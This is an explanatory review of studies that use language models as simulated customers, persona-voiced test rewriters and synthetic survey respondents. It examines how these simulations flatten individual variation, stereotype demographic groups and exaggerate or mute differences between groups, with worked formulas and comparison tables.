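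Simulated customers are also too cheerful and too similar to one another. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. In customer-service chats, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, but the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive.

The researchers also measured flattening in actions such as liking, sharing and buying. They divided how much each user's behaviour varied over time by how much users differed from one another. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so simulated users would be much harder to tell apart, even though the models had each person's history.

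### Behaviour that simulators capture, miss and invent

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, from May 2026, compared 24 simulators more systematically, though on coding and writing tasks. The researchers took 5,000 real chatbot conversations for each kind of task and had each simulator pursue the same goals. Another model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.

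If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, two sums show the two ways a simulator can go wrong:

missed behaviour = Σ P(c) × ln[P(c) / Q(c)]

invented behaviour = Σ Q(c) × ln[Q(c) / P(c)]

If 10% of real conversations but only 1% of simulated ones fall in a cluster, that cluster adds 0.10 × ln 10 = 0.23 to the first sum and subtracts only 0.02 from the second. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, scored 0.260 for missed behaviour and 0.256 for invented behaviour. Both figures were 0.025 when the researchers compared real users with other real users who had similar goals. Gemini did worse on writing, at 0.482 and 0.471.

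The researchers published a breakdown of these behaviours for Gemini on coding:

- **Captured:** asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors.
- **Missed:** terse messages, bare commands and businesslike exchanges without pleasantries.
- **Invented:** constant enthusiasm, frequent thanks, and greetings and farewells.

The lists are based on words that were distinctive in another model's descriptions, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a coding simulator can criticize an answer and still be too friendly.

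Many of the simulators also behaved alike, especially those from the same company. If several of them give an agent the same score, they may share the same error.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems across 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. They compared about 1,000 real conversations with conversations generated by seven simulators. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as "a human user", wrote 418. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. This makes the chatbot's task easier than it would be with real users, because it gets this information without asking.

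### Changing the instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the simulated customer to behave differently. In *Lost in Simulation*, the researchers told GPT-4o to use polite expressions at most once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points to 15.4 for AAVE speakers, but rose by 2.4 points to 14.1 for SAE speakers. It also fell for Indian and Kenyan participants and rose slightly for Nigerians.

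The instruction almost closed the gap between the dialects, but probably not by making the simulator write more like AAVE speakers, who were no less polite than SAE speakers. It also lowered the simulated success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, which is closer to the AAVE speakers' average and further from the SAE speakers'. Anything else that made the simulator worse at shopping could have had a similar effect.

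Chance may also explain some of the change. When the researchers sorted the tasks again after changing the instruction, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if the agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, two sets of five runs with the same prompt will give different numbers of successes about 75% of the time. Running the original prompt a second time would have shown how many tasks move by chance.

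The study's only test of demographic personas varied the simulated customer's country. The researchers gave the simulator a typical first name and a city, for example "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The researchers saw no obvious stereotypes or cultural references in the conversations. The calibration results are too mixed to assume that adding a nationality makes a simulated customer more accurate.

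More elaborate prompts have had side effects. Zhou and colleagues' corrective persona prompt reduced the share of GPT-5-mini's turns that were polite from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But it also raised the share of turns expressing uncertainty from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share containing a dash from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people.

Liu and colleagues gave their simulators personas tailored to the conversation, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes for a question about managing the disease. This made self-disclosure much less realistic. On a scale where 0 means that simulated users reveal the same kinds of personal information as real ones, GPT-5.2's score rose from 58.0 with the generic persona to 91.5 with a tailored one. The simulator seems to mention details because they are in the persona, whereas a real patient may just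 ask the question. The tailored personas made little difference to what simulated users asked for or the feedback they gave.

None of these experiments gave the simulator an explicit style profile based on how one dialect or age group really writes.

### Training on real conversations

Another approach is to train a model on what real users wrote. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, UserLM, a small model trained to produce users' messages, was the closest simulator overall. It had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. It also overcorrected for length, writing only 90 words per conversation.

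Training a simulator for one setting may not help in another. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a score out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The four models trained to imitate users or humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. HumanLM-opinion scored lowest, but it did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding in the comparison of 24 simulators.

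The best results came from training a simulator on the kind of conversation it would later imitate. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used chats between customers and merchants' automated assistants on a mobile app. The goal was to reproduce whether the customer gave contact details, which 51.24% of the real customers in the test set did. When general-purpose models played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 79.7% (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro).

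The simulator, also called TRACER, learned in two stages. It first learned to imitate real customers' replies. It then held whole conversations with an assistant and earned rewards for matching how the real customer's interest changed, which Claude had rated from 0 to 5 at every turn. TRACER earned more if its interest ended at the same level as the real customer's and rose and fell in a similar way, even if at a different pace.

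After the first stage of training, the simulated customers were fairly convincing in conversation but still a very poor guide to outcomes. Judges shown one real and one simulated conversation picked the real one 61.8% of the time, down from over 98% when the simulator was a general-purpose model. However, only 12.2% of the simulated customers gave their contact details. After the second stage, the judges were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and 50.5% of the simulated customers gave their contact details.

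The errors are larger within small groups of customers than the near-perfect average suggests. The researchers sorted the real conversations into 762 groups of customers who had similar profiles and had approached the same merchant with similar needs. Within these groups, the simulated and real shares differed by 16.5 percentage points on average, compared with 41.9 points for the best untrained model. Some of the difference is due to chance, because each group contains only about five conversations.

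TRACER was also better at ranking assistants than at predicting their exact results. Its ranking of seven assistants was very close to one from people playing the same kinds of customer (rank correlation 0.955). But with every assistant, it gave contact details more often than those people did, by 7 to 20 percentage points. A developer could reasonably use it to choose between two assistants, but not to forecast how many customers either would win.

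The customer profiles included age, education, location and a personality that Claude inferred from the start of each real conversation. The published scores are averages over all customers. A simulator could match the overall rate while making older customers too willing and younger ones too reluctant, so showing that TRACER represents either group would require separate results for each.

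## Test questions rewritten in the voices of personas

Rewriting a test question in a persona's voice is meant to change only its wording, whereas a model playing a customer also chooses what to ask and what to reveal. Most research in this area does not try to determine whether the new wording resembles how a real group writes.

### From one question to 1,200 versions

Truong and colleagues started with 100 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas. One reads "A person from a small town, who has not traveled much" and adds a liking for meat and potato stew. They made 12 variants of each description by adding one of these traits:

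- native language: Chinese, English or Spanish
- gender or sexual identity: male, female or LGBTQ+
- education: less than high school, high school or college
- age: teenager, adult or elderly

Each persona therefore combines a job, interest or outlook with only one added demographic trait, such as age or level of schooling.

Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, rewrote texts from three tests: questions about short passages (CoQA), common-sense questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA) and data-science programming tasks (DS-1000). The instructions were to use their own words, keep the key information and add nothing. They did not cover slang, spelling or sentence length, so the models had to infer how someone who left school early writes. Ten open models then answered the rewritten questions.

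A rewrite that drops a fact can make a question unanswerable, and the lower score would then look like sensitivity to style. One published rewrite changes "Nicole" to "the daughter", "Shanghai" to "China" and "last October" to "a while back". Gemma and Qwen therefore also checked whether each correct answer still followed from the rewritten text. Their judgments matched in about 85% of cases, and a text stayed in the test if at least 75% of its questions passed this check.

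The check has weaknesses. The main results rely on Gemma's decisions, but when the researchers changed 77 correct answers to wrong ones, Gemma accepted 13% of the wrong answers, while Qwen accepted none. The 75% rule also lets some unanswerable questions through, although removing those questions individually made no meaningful difference.

Truong and colleagues made two further adjustments. Because any rewriting might lower scores, they compared the persona versions with versions that the same model had rewritten in standard American English. They also corrected for difficulty, since hard questions may fail the check more often, and a persona that lost many of them would look better than it should. They sorted the original questions into ten difficulty groups and calculated

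corrected score = Σ (nₖ / n) × sₖ, summed over the groups,

where nₖ / n is group k's share of the original questions and sₖ is the score on the group's surviving questions. Suppose that a test is half easy and half hard, and that a model gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. If 90% of the easy questions but only 50% of the hard ones survive, the raw score is 72%. The corrected score is 65%, as it would be if every question had survived.

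### How far scores and rankings move

The paper reports an average gap between the best and worst quarters of personas of 20 percentage points on CoQA, 11 on CosmosQA and 28 on DS-1000, but these figures appear to be relative changes. For example, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on DS-1000 fell from 18% to 12%, a drop of a third but only 6 percentage points. On CosmosQA it fell from 78% to 73%.

Choosing the best and worst personas by their scores also guarantees some gap, even if style has no effect. Better evidence of an effect is the same personas lowering scores across different models. This happened on CoQA, where the average correlation between models was 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where a persona's effect on one model barely predicted its effect on another.

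All ten models read the same rewritten passages, so either a difficult style or a missing fact could make them fail together and produce the high correlation on CoQA. Given the checks, missing facts probably do not explain the whole effect, but they may explain part of it.

Rankings changed less than scores. Most of the ten models moved by only one or two places, partly because the researchers had chosen models of very different ability. They then simulated the effect on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, where scores are closer together, and found that a model could fall by as many as 19 places or rise by as many as 14. This simulation changes only one model's score. In practice, a difficult style would lower many competitors' scores too, so the real shifts would probably be smaller.

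### Does a richer persona avoid stereotypes?

Truong and colleagues combined traits with jobs and interests partly to avoid reinforcing stereotypes or letting one characteristic dominate, but their results suggest that one often did. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tests. Nine had "less than high school-educated" added to their description, and four had "elderly". One was a museum educator who runs wine and art workshops but did not finish high school, an odd combination that a manual review for contradictions had not removed.

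For example, with Llama 3 8B on CosmosQA, adding different traits to the same description changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Accuracy varied by only 9 points across the 100 descriptions without added traits. The same pattern held for the other models.

At least three of the 14 personas also live in a small town, although only three of the 100 original descriptions mention one. This is weak evidence about rural identity, because two of the three share the same description, of the person who eats stew and has not travelled. The study did not vary place on its own, so the town, the lack of travel or the added trait could be responsible.

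The study does not compare its rewrites with text by people who left school early, older people or any other group it names. The rewrites were varied, with a wider range of word sequences than the original tests and an average similarity of 0.66 between versions of the same text, where 1 would mean identical. But a model with 12 different stereotypes would also produce varied text. Truong and colleagues describe the results as showing how models respond to their own assumptions about language.

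On CoQA, the models' rewrites for the worst personas were closer in reading level to the original passages than their rewrites for the best personas. The originals were at nearly grade 9 in American schools, the worst personas' rewrites were at about grade 8, and the best personas' were between grades 11 and 12.

### Giving the persona explicit writing habits

Doan and colleagues found that only 1.4% of 200,000 PersonaHub descriptions contained a cue to how the person writes. PersonaFactory, their system for restyling chatbot conversations, adds explicit style settings.

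To test the effect, they expressed the same personas in different formats and had Gemma 4 31B rewrite 800 prompts. Another model judged whether each rewrite showed the persona's style and still made the same request:

| Persona format | Average words | Style adopted | Request kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| One sentence, as in PersonaHub | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Short profile with a style description | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
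| PersonaFactory | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

With the full profile, rewrites matched the specified style far more often but preserved the request less often, by almost four percentage points. Nearly all of that drop came from prompts rewritten in another language, where the share of rewrites that preserved the request fell from 99.6% to 89.2%. In English it fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%.

This check was lenient about additions. Under a stricter one, only 74.0% of the user messages in the released collection made exactly the same request as the original, and 18.5% contained added content. For example, one user had asked for examples of situations that call for quick decisions, and the rewrite in the voice of an asylum policy adviser asked about asylum cases. The rewrites kept the core request in 97.2% of messages, which may be enough for training a chatbot. Test questions need a stricter standard,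 because a small addition can change the correct answer.

### Why passing as human is not enough

Doan and colleagues also tested whether the rewrites pass as human. They gave four models 34 rewrites and 34 real chat messages and asked whether a person had written each one. The models called 83% to 89% of the rewrites human, but their overall accuracy was 50.5% to 57.4%, close to guessing, so the high rates are limited evidence that the rewrites pass as human.

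Half the texts were real, so

accuracy = ½ × (real messages called human) + ½ × (rewrites called machine-written).

MiniMax-M2.5 labeled 89.2% of the rewrites human and had an accuracy of 50.5%, so it must also have labeled about 90% of the real messages human. Its high figure for the rewrites mostly reflects a general tendency to label messages human.

People thought 59% of the rewrites were written by humans and were right about 55% of all the texts they judged, based on only 85 answers. A classifier trained for the task did much better. Given a real message and its rewrite, it told them apart 84.6% of the time, compared with 75.9% when the rewrite used no persona, so adding a persona made the text easier to detect.

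Exaggerated casual style seems to help some rewrites pass as human-written. In another comparison, models saw a real English message next to its rewrite and picked the one that seemed more like something a person had typed. When the persona had a background but no style layer, MiniMax-M2.5 picked the real message more often (43.4% to 33.7%, with the rest undecided). With the style layer, it picked the rewrite more often (67.6% to 17.6%). These rewrites used greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real users do, so Doan and colleagues do not treat the preference as evidence of realism.

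Even a perfect result would not show whether the messages resemble those of a particular group, because the judges only had to decide whether a human or a machine wrote each one. A message written for a 70-year-old persona could pass even if it sounded like a 25-year-old. It could also pass if every 70-year-old persona wrote the same way, since each message is judged on its own.

In their one comparison with real groups, Doan and colleagues correlated the writing habits of personas with those of real users across 162 combinations of country and language. The correlation was 0.48 for slang and 0.24 for starting in lower case, but about −0.3 for emoji, so groups that used more emoji in reality tended to use fewer in the rewrites. The personas reproduced some differences between languages but not those between countries that share a language. The comparison did not cover age or schooling.

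When the system rewrote real messages, variety within the whole population also fell. The average distance between the messages' styles dropped from 0.857 to 0.737. This distance rose when the starting messages were synthetic, because those had been very uniform.

### Checking rewrites against real users' words

*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* used a more relevant measure. It had Llama 2 paraphrase short accounts of social situations in the styles of men, women and three age groups, then scored the paraphrases with LexHub, a tool based on the vocabulary of social media users who had stated their age and gender. A positive gender score means the words are more typical of women.

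For gender, they calculated

agreement = share of pairs in which the female version scores higher than the male version.

Agreement was 72% when the prompt named only the groups and 64% when it also described their supposed styles. Random differences would give about 50%. The longer prompt described men as direct, forceful and competitive, and women as tentative, supportive and inclined to apologise.

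The drop may be due to chance. With about 195 situations, a simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a z of 1.7, which is not significant. The 72% was also the best result from eight combinations of sampling settings, and the other seven gave between 53% and 70%. The safest conclusion is that the description did not reliably help.

The most likely reason is that the description didn't suit the test. People apologise, interrupt and compete in conversation, but the texts were brief accounts of events, such as a Halloween outing. LexHub scores individual words, and "be more tentative" does not specify which words women use more often. The total scores for the male and female versions were 484 points apart without the description and 200 apart with it, so the description made the vocabularies less distinct.

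A larger gap is not necessarily more accurate, however, because agreement measures only the direction of a difference and does not penalise exaggeration. The paraphrases that named only the group show signs of exaggeration. "Buddy" and "buddies" appear 185 times in the male versions, and "totally" 753 times in the young versions of 1,954 texts.

Some paraphrases changed the meaning as well. The researchers found invented details, often extra niceness or politeness, in 32% of the paraphrases that models got wrong only in the female version, compared with 9% of those they got wrong only in the male version. These percentages seem to be based on fewer than 30 texts each, but they show how a stereotype can change the content of a question when only its style was supposed to change.

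Truong and colleagues cite this study as a reason not to give their models a style guide. The study only weakly supports that choice because its result concerns gender and one older model. It also provides little evidence about instructions based on measured habits, because its guide was a list of broad generalisations.

### Describing habits without naming a group

Dou and colleagues based their instructions on individual people. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 online workers used an AI system for maths tutoring or for writing a document. GPT-4o compared some of these with simulated conversations and listed how the real users differed. The final list for document writing has 15 style attributes, including grammatical errors, capital letters, sentence fragments, slang and politeness. The list for tutoring has 12.

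GPT-4o then used each person's conversation to write a profile of their habits. Each simulated user received one person's profile, which didn't mention age, schooling or any other demographic trait. Some profiles also covered what the person knew or wanted and how they interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification.

The researchers tested whether AI assistants received similar ratings from conversations with simulated and real users. These are the correlations:

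| Added to the simulated user's instructions | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.607 | 0.545 |
| Writing style | 0.623 | 0.583 |
| A range for message length | 0.657 | 0.707 |
| Interaction style | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Full profile | 0.647 | 0.704 |

Writing style alone made almost no difference. For document writing, a length limit did as well as the full profile, although the full profile did better when the researchers compared ratings of the finished documents (0.807 against 0.744).

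Dou and colleagues suggest that modern assistants cope well with surface differences in writing. But the simulated users often failed to adopt the style they were given, particularly when it called for grammatical errors and sentence fragments, so the assistants may never have received the kind of writing the profiles described. Even with a style profile, the simulated users' document-writing messages averaged 83 words, compared with 33 for real users.

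A correlation can also miss an effect like the one Truong and colleagues report. If unusual spelling lowers every assistant's rating by one point, the assistants' order and the correlation both stay the same. Wording could therefore matter a lot to users without affecting how well a simulation ranks assistants.

Each profile comes from the same conversation that the simulation then tries to match. The results therefore show how well a model can imitate a person whose behaviour is already known, but not that it could predict how someone new would write.

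Leaving the group unnamed removes the prompt to stereotype it, but also makes it impossible to say how well an assistant serves that group. The workers were experienced online contractors in the United States, Britain and Australia, and the researchers collected no personal information about them. A test with style profiles can estimate an assistant's success with each style. To turn this into a result for a group, a researcher also needs to know how common each style is among its members:

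success for the group = Σ P(style | group) × success with that style.

Suppose an assistant succeeds with 80% of complete requests and 50% of vague ones. If 20% of older users write vaguely, it succeeds with 74% of their requests. If 60% do, it succeeds with 62%. The style test gives the same results in both cases. The formula also assumes that people who write alike make equally difficult requests, which may not be true of different age groups.

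The missing figures on how common each writing habit is in a group have to come from people who have stated their age, schooling or home region and agreed to provide their writing. The questions that Sharifi and colleagues collected from older people could be used to build realistic profiles for that group, but 27 people are too few to establish those figures.

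## Survey answers: how personas exaggerate differences between groups

Survey questions with set answers are useful for judging personas because pollsters have put the same questions to thousands of real people and recorded their age, schooling, race and politics. A researcher can compare the gap between two groups in a national survey with the gap between the personas of those groups. The survey gives a much firmer estimate of the real gap than the few dozen people per group in *A Tale of Two Identities*. Set answers can't show how personas differ from people in spelling, tone or sentence length, but a model that exaggerates differences in opinion may well exaggerate differences in writing too.

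*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, gave ChatGPT the characteristics of real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas rated their feelings towards various groups on a cold-to-warm "feeling thermometer". Their average ratings looked much like those of the real participants, as in the voting study by Argyle and colleagues.

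The links between traits and ratings were much less accurate. Bisbee and colleagues used regression to estimate how each trait is associated with higher or lower ratings when the other traits stay the same. Allen Porter reports in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article for political campaigners, that 48% of these relationships differed significantly from those among real people. Nearly a third of those, or roughly 15% of all the relationships, pointed in the opposite direction. Results also changed when the researchers adjusted the prompt or repeated the exercise three months later with an updated model.

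### Pew's comparison with its own kind of polling

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* on 30 September 2026. In it, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested "digital twins", newer synthetic personas built to copy individual real people, by comparing their answers with those from high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

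The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. These two errors often go together. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, compared with 98% of the Democratic twins and 10% of the Republican twins. The twins make Democratic support look almost unanimous and widen the gap between the parties from 30 points to 88.

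Pew had already warned in May 2026, as Porter notes, that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree.

Pew has a stake in the question because its work is interviewing people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. But university researchers found the same exaggeration in two other surveys and measured its size.

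### Can a persona beat a lookup table?

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) took ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which in their data covers 63 countries. They tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.3 70B). For each question, the models received the profiles of about 100 real respondents and predicted each person's answer.

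The American profiles listed age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. The international profiles listed country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. The model chose a single answer in one version of the prompt and gave a probability for every option in another.

An accuracy of 59% means little on its own, because if 60% of people choose the same answer, always guessing that answer is right 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore used half of the human data to build a lookup table. It predicts the most common answer among people with similar demographics, or among a broader group if there are too few close matches. They then tested the table and the models on the same people from the other half.

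These are the percentages of correct predictions when the models gave a single answer:

| Predictor | American attitudes | World values |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 24.9 |

No model beat the table of past answers. On the American questions, logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts answers from the same demographics, did better than the table, at 62.2%. When a model plays a 70-year-old Texan with a college degree, a researcher learns nothing about that person's answer beyond what the table already contains, however vivid the character. For world values, the model's answer is usually worse than the table's.

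The comparison is a little unfair to personas in one respect. If a group splits 70% to 30%, always guessing the majority answer would be correct 70% of the time. Personas that reproduced the split perfectly, but couldn't tell who was in the minority, would be correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. They would score lower even though a silicon sample is supposed to reproduce the split.

The version with probabilities avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues scored it with log-loss, −ln q, where q is the probability given to the person's real answer. Lower is better, and the same penalty is used to train language models. On the American questions, Sonnet averaged 0.84 and the table 0.81, which means they typically gave the real answer probabilities of about 43% and 44%. On world values, the figures were about 15.3% and 15.7%. The table still scored better than every model, but its lead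 over the best ones was small by this fairer measure.

A more serious objection is that the table needs thousands of real answers to the same question, while the models received none in the prompt. A company that wants opinions on a new product or law has no such table. But without human answers, it also can't check whether the personas are right, and they may be less accurate on new questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight, a company that sells surveys of its own panel of real people, tested a simulation called THESEUS. The simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This suggests that synthetic surveys are most accurate on questions for which pollsters already have many answers, but Verasight profits if synthetic respondents fail, so its results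 need independent confirmation.

### How much a group explains

To measure stereotyping, Chen and colleagues asked how much of the variation in people's answers comes from the group they belong to. The measure is called eta-squared:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

η² ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where the group determines the answer completely. The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the η² for real people, so a positive value means that the model's answers depend more on group than real people's answers do.

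The exaggeration is most extreme for confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Someone who relied on the models would wrongly conclude that liberals and conservatives differ greatly in how much they trust banks. For attitudes to gender roles, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

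Most questions showed a much smaller distortion than the banks question. With single answers, the median index was between 0.026 and 0.081 on the American survey and between 0.030 and 0.136 on the international one, depending on the model. Group membership therefore typically explained an extra 3 to 14 percentage points of the variation. Counting each model separately, the index differed significantly from zero in 28 of 40 cases for the American survey and 114 of 128 for the international one. The most striking examples concern politics rather than age, schooling or place.

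Using larger models did not reduce the exaggeration. With single answers, the median was higher for Sonnet than for Haiku on both surveys, and higher for the 70B Llama than for the 8B one. Lutz and colleagues had also found that their larger models wrote more stereotyped self-descriptions.

Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of the common worry that models "flatten" groups, by which they mean erasing the differences between groups. In the other sense of flattening, a loss of variety within each group, their result may be partly the same problem. A model can raise η² by moving groups apart or by making the members of each group more alike. An invented example with two groups of equal size and a five-point scale shows both:

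| Invented data | Average answers | Variance within groups | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.20 | 3% |
| Personas too far apart | 2.0 and 4.0 | 1.20 | 45% |
| Personas too alike within each group | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.16 | 20% |

In the last row, the personas have exactly the right averages. In both groups, 80% answer 3, but the rest answer 2 in one group and 4 in the other. Group membership seems about six times as important as it is because no persona gives an unusual answer.

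The two causes call for different remedies. If the averages are wrong, the model represents the groups inaccurately. If the averages are right but the answers vary too little, asking for probabilities instead of single answers may help. Doing so made the overall distributions much more realistic. On a scale where 0 means identical to the human distribution, the models scored 0.056 to 0.090 on the American questions with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. But the median stereotyping index stayed positive in every case, so a lack of variety in single answers is probably not the whole explanation.

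In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and found that personas distort how closely people's opinions on different questions are related. A persona can therefore give answers that are each plausible but form a combination that is unusual among real people.

### What the exaggeration does to a decision

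Chen and colleagues also simulated the common business decision of choosing which group to target. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the largest and smallest shares. The gap was two to four times as large among personas as among real people. The most extreme group among personas differed from the most extreme group among real people in 50% to 72% of cases.

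A wrong choice matters little when the real groups barely differ. Personas that create a difference where none exists are more worrying. Chen and colleagues counted a split as spurious if the real gap was at most 10 points and the personas' gap was at least 25. On the world values questions, this happened in up to 41% of cases. A charity relying on such personas might write separate appeals for older and younger donors who in fact agree.

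A model can exaggerate a gap between groups even when it has learned nothing false about them. As in the German dialect tests, it may follow a weak association every time, which would turn a real gap of 10 points between older and younger people (55% against 45%) into one of 100 points (100% against 0%). A persona survey then combines many such guesses into what looks like a measurement of the group.

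### Unusual combinations and the order of a profile

People have sometimes suggested using synthetic respondents to hear from groups that pollsters struggle to reach. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested this idea with 18 models on policy questions from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American election survey. The models did better than random guessing, and the larger commercial ones generally did best. But accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans.

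This is probably because the models relied heavily on party. Shor and colleagues found much less evidence that they accurately used the other characteristics in a profile. Suppose that 30% of all Republicans support a policy but 55% of Black Republicans do. A model that uses only party will predict 30% for both groups, which is 25 points too low for Black Republicans. This method works well for people who fit their party's usual pattern but fails most for those who don't, and researchers know least about these people.

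This is a particular concern for personas that have only an age, a level of schooling and a home region. Shor and colleagues note that in the study by Bisbee and colleagues, performance fell when the prompt left out party and ideology. Without this strongest clue, the model has to rely on characteristics it uses poorly, but including it may produce answers that reflect little else.

Shor and colleagues also changed the order in which a profile listed its facts, while keeping the facts and their wording the same. This alone could move estimated public support for a policy by ten percentage points or more. The usual margin of error for a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about three points, so the order of the facts, which most researchers would never think to report, can affect an estimate more than random sampling error does. Adding more personas would not reveal the problem, because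 every persona lists its facts in the same order.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) mapped the many choices in making a silicon sample and found that a very small number of them can greatly change how well it matches human data. Many of the options are defensible, so a researcher who tries several and reports the best match will overstate how well the method works on new questions, even without meaning to mislead.

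### How a good total can hide bad group results

Errors for different groups can cancel out. If wᵍ is group g's share of the population and eᵍ is the error in its estimated support, then

error in the total = Σ wᵍ × eᵍ, summed over all groups.

Here is an invented case with two parties of equal size:

| Support for a policy | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 50% |
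| Personas that exaggerate | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Personas that play down differences | 55% | 45% | 50% |

All three rows give the same total, so a pollster who checks only the total cannot tell an accurate simulation from two very inaccurate ones. Small groups also have little effect on the total. If Black Republicans are 1% of the sample, misestimating their support by 25 points changes the total by a quarter of a point.

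Verasight's comparisons with real survey data show this exaggeration. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (2025), Morris and the company's data team matched 1,500 real adults with synthetic ones. The average error for the whole population ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later summarised the results for frequently asked political questions. The totals came within four points, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. (The first report's own summary puts the subgroup average at 8 points.) For example, GPT-4o mini overstated the share of Black respondents who disapproved of Trump by 15 points, according to Futurism. Most Black Americans do disapprove of Trump, so the model exaggerated a real tendency.

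Verasight reports that THESEUS pulled every group towards an even split, which makes opposing parties look more alike than they are. This matches the last row of the invented table but conflicts with the results from Pew and from Chen and colleagues, which showed exaggerated differences. THESEUS's error was 6.6 points for the public as a whole, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

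Some models widen the gaps between groups and others narrow them, possibly because the simulations work differently. No single correction, such as halving every gap, would work for all of them, so a researcher needs real answers from each group to know which way to adjust. Simulating more people did little to help in Verasight's test, where increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

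### Where synthetic answers come close

The best results come from tasks that do not depend on differences between groups. In 2025, researchers from PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy, and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive published a study of 57 surveys, with 9,300 human responses, in which people rated how likely they were to buy personal care products. When the researchers asked models for a rating directly, the spread of answers was unrealistic. So they had the models explain their reactions in words, then used embeddings to compare each reply with reference statements for each point on the scale. A lukewarm reply might count mostly as a 3 and partly as a 4.

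This method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. That reliability is a sensible upper limit for any simulation, because two groups of real people asked about the same products won't agree perfectly. If the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.80, for example, synthetic ratings with a correlation of 0.72 to the human ones would score 90%. The spread of the synthetic answers was also fairly realistic.

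This is a strong result, and it covers far more surveys than most studies of personas. It fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the answer format strongly affects the overall distribution. Both organisations have a commercial interest in cheaper market research, just as Verasight has one in human panels. The main limit is that the 90% describes only how average interest varies from one product to another. A company could use the method to drop the weakest of ten toothpaste ideas. But to learn whether people over 65 want a different toothpaste from people under 30, it would need to compare the personas with real customers in each age group, since the same average could come from any of the three rows in the table above.

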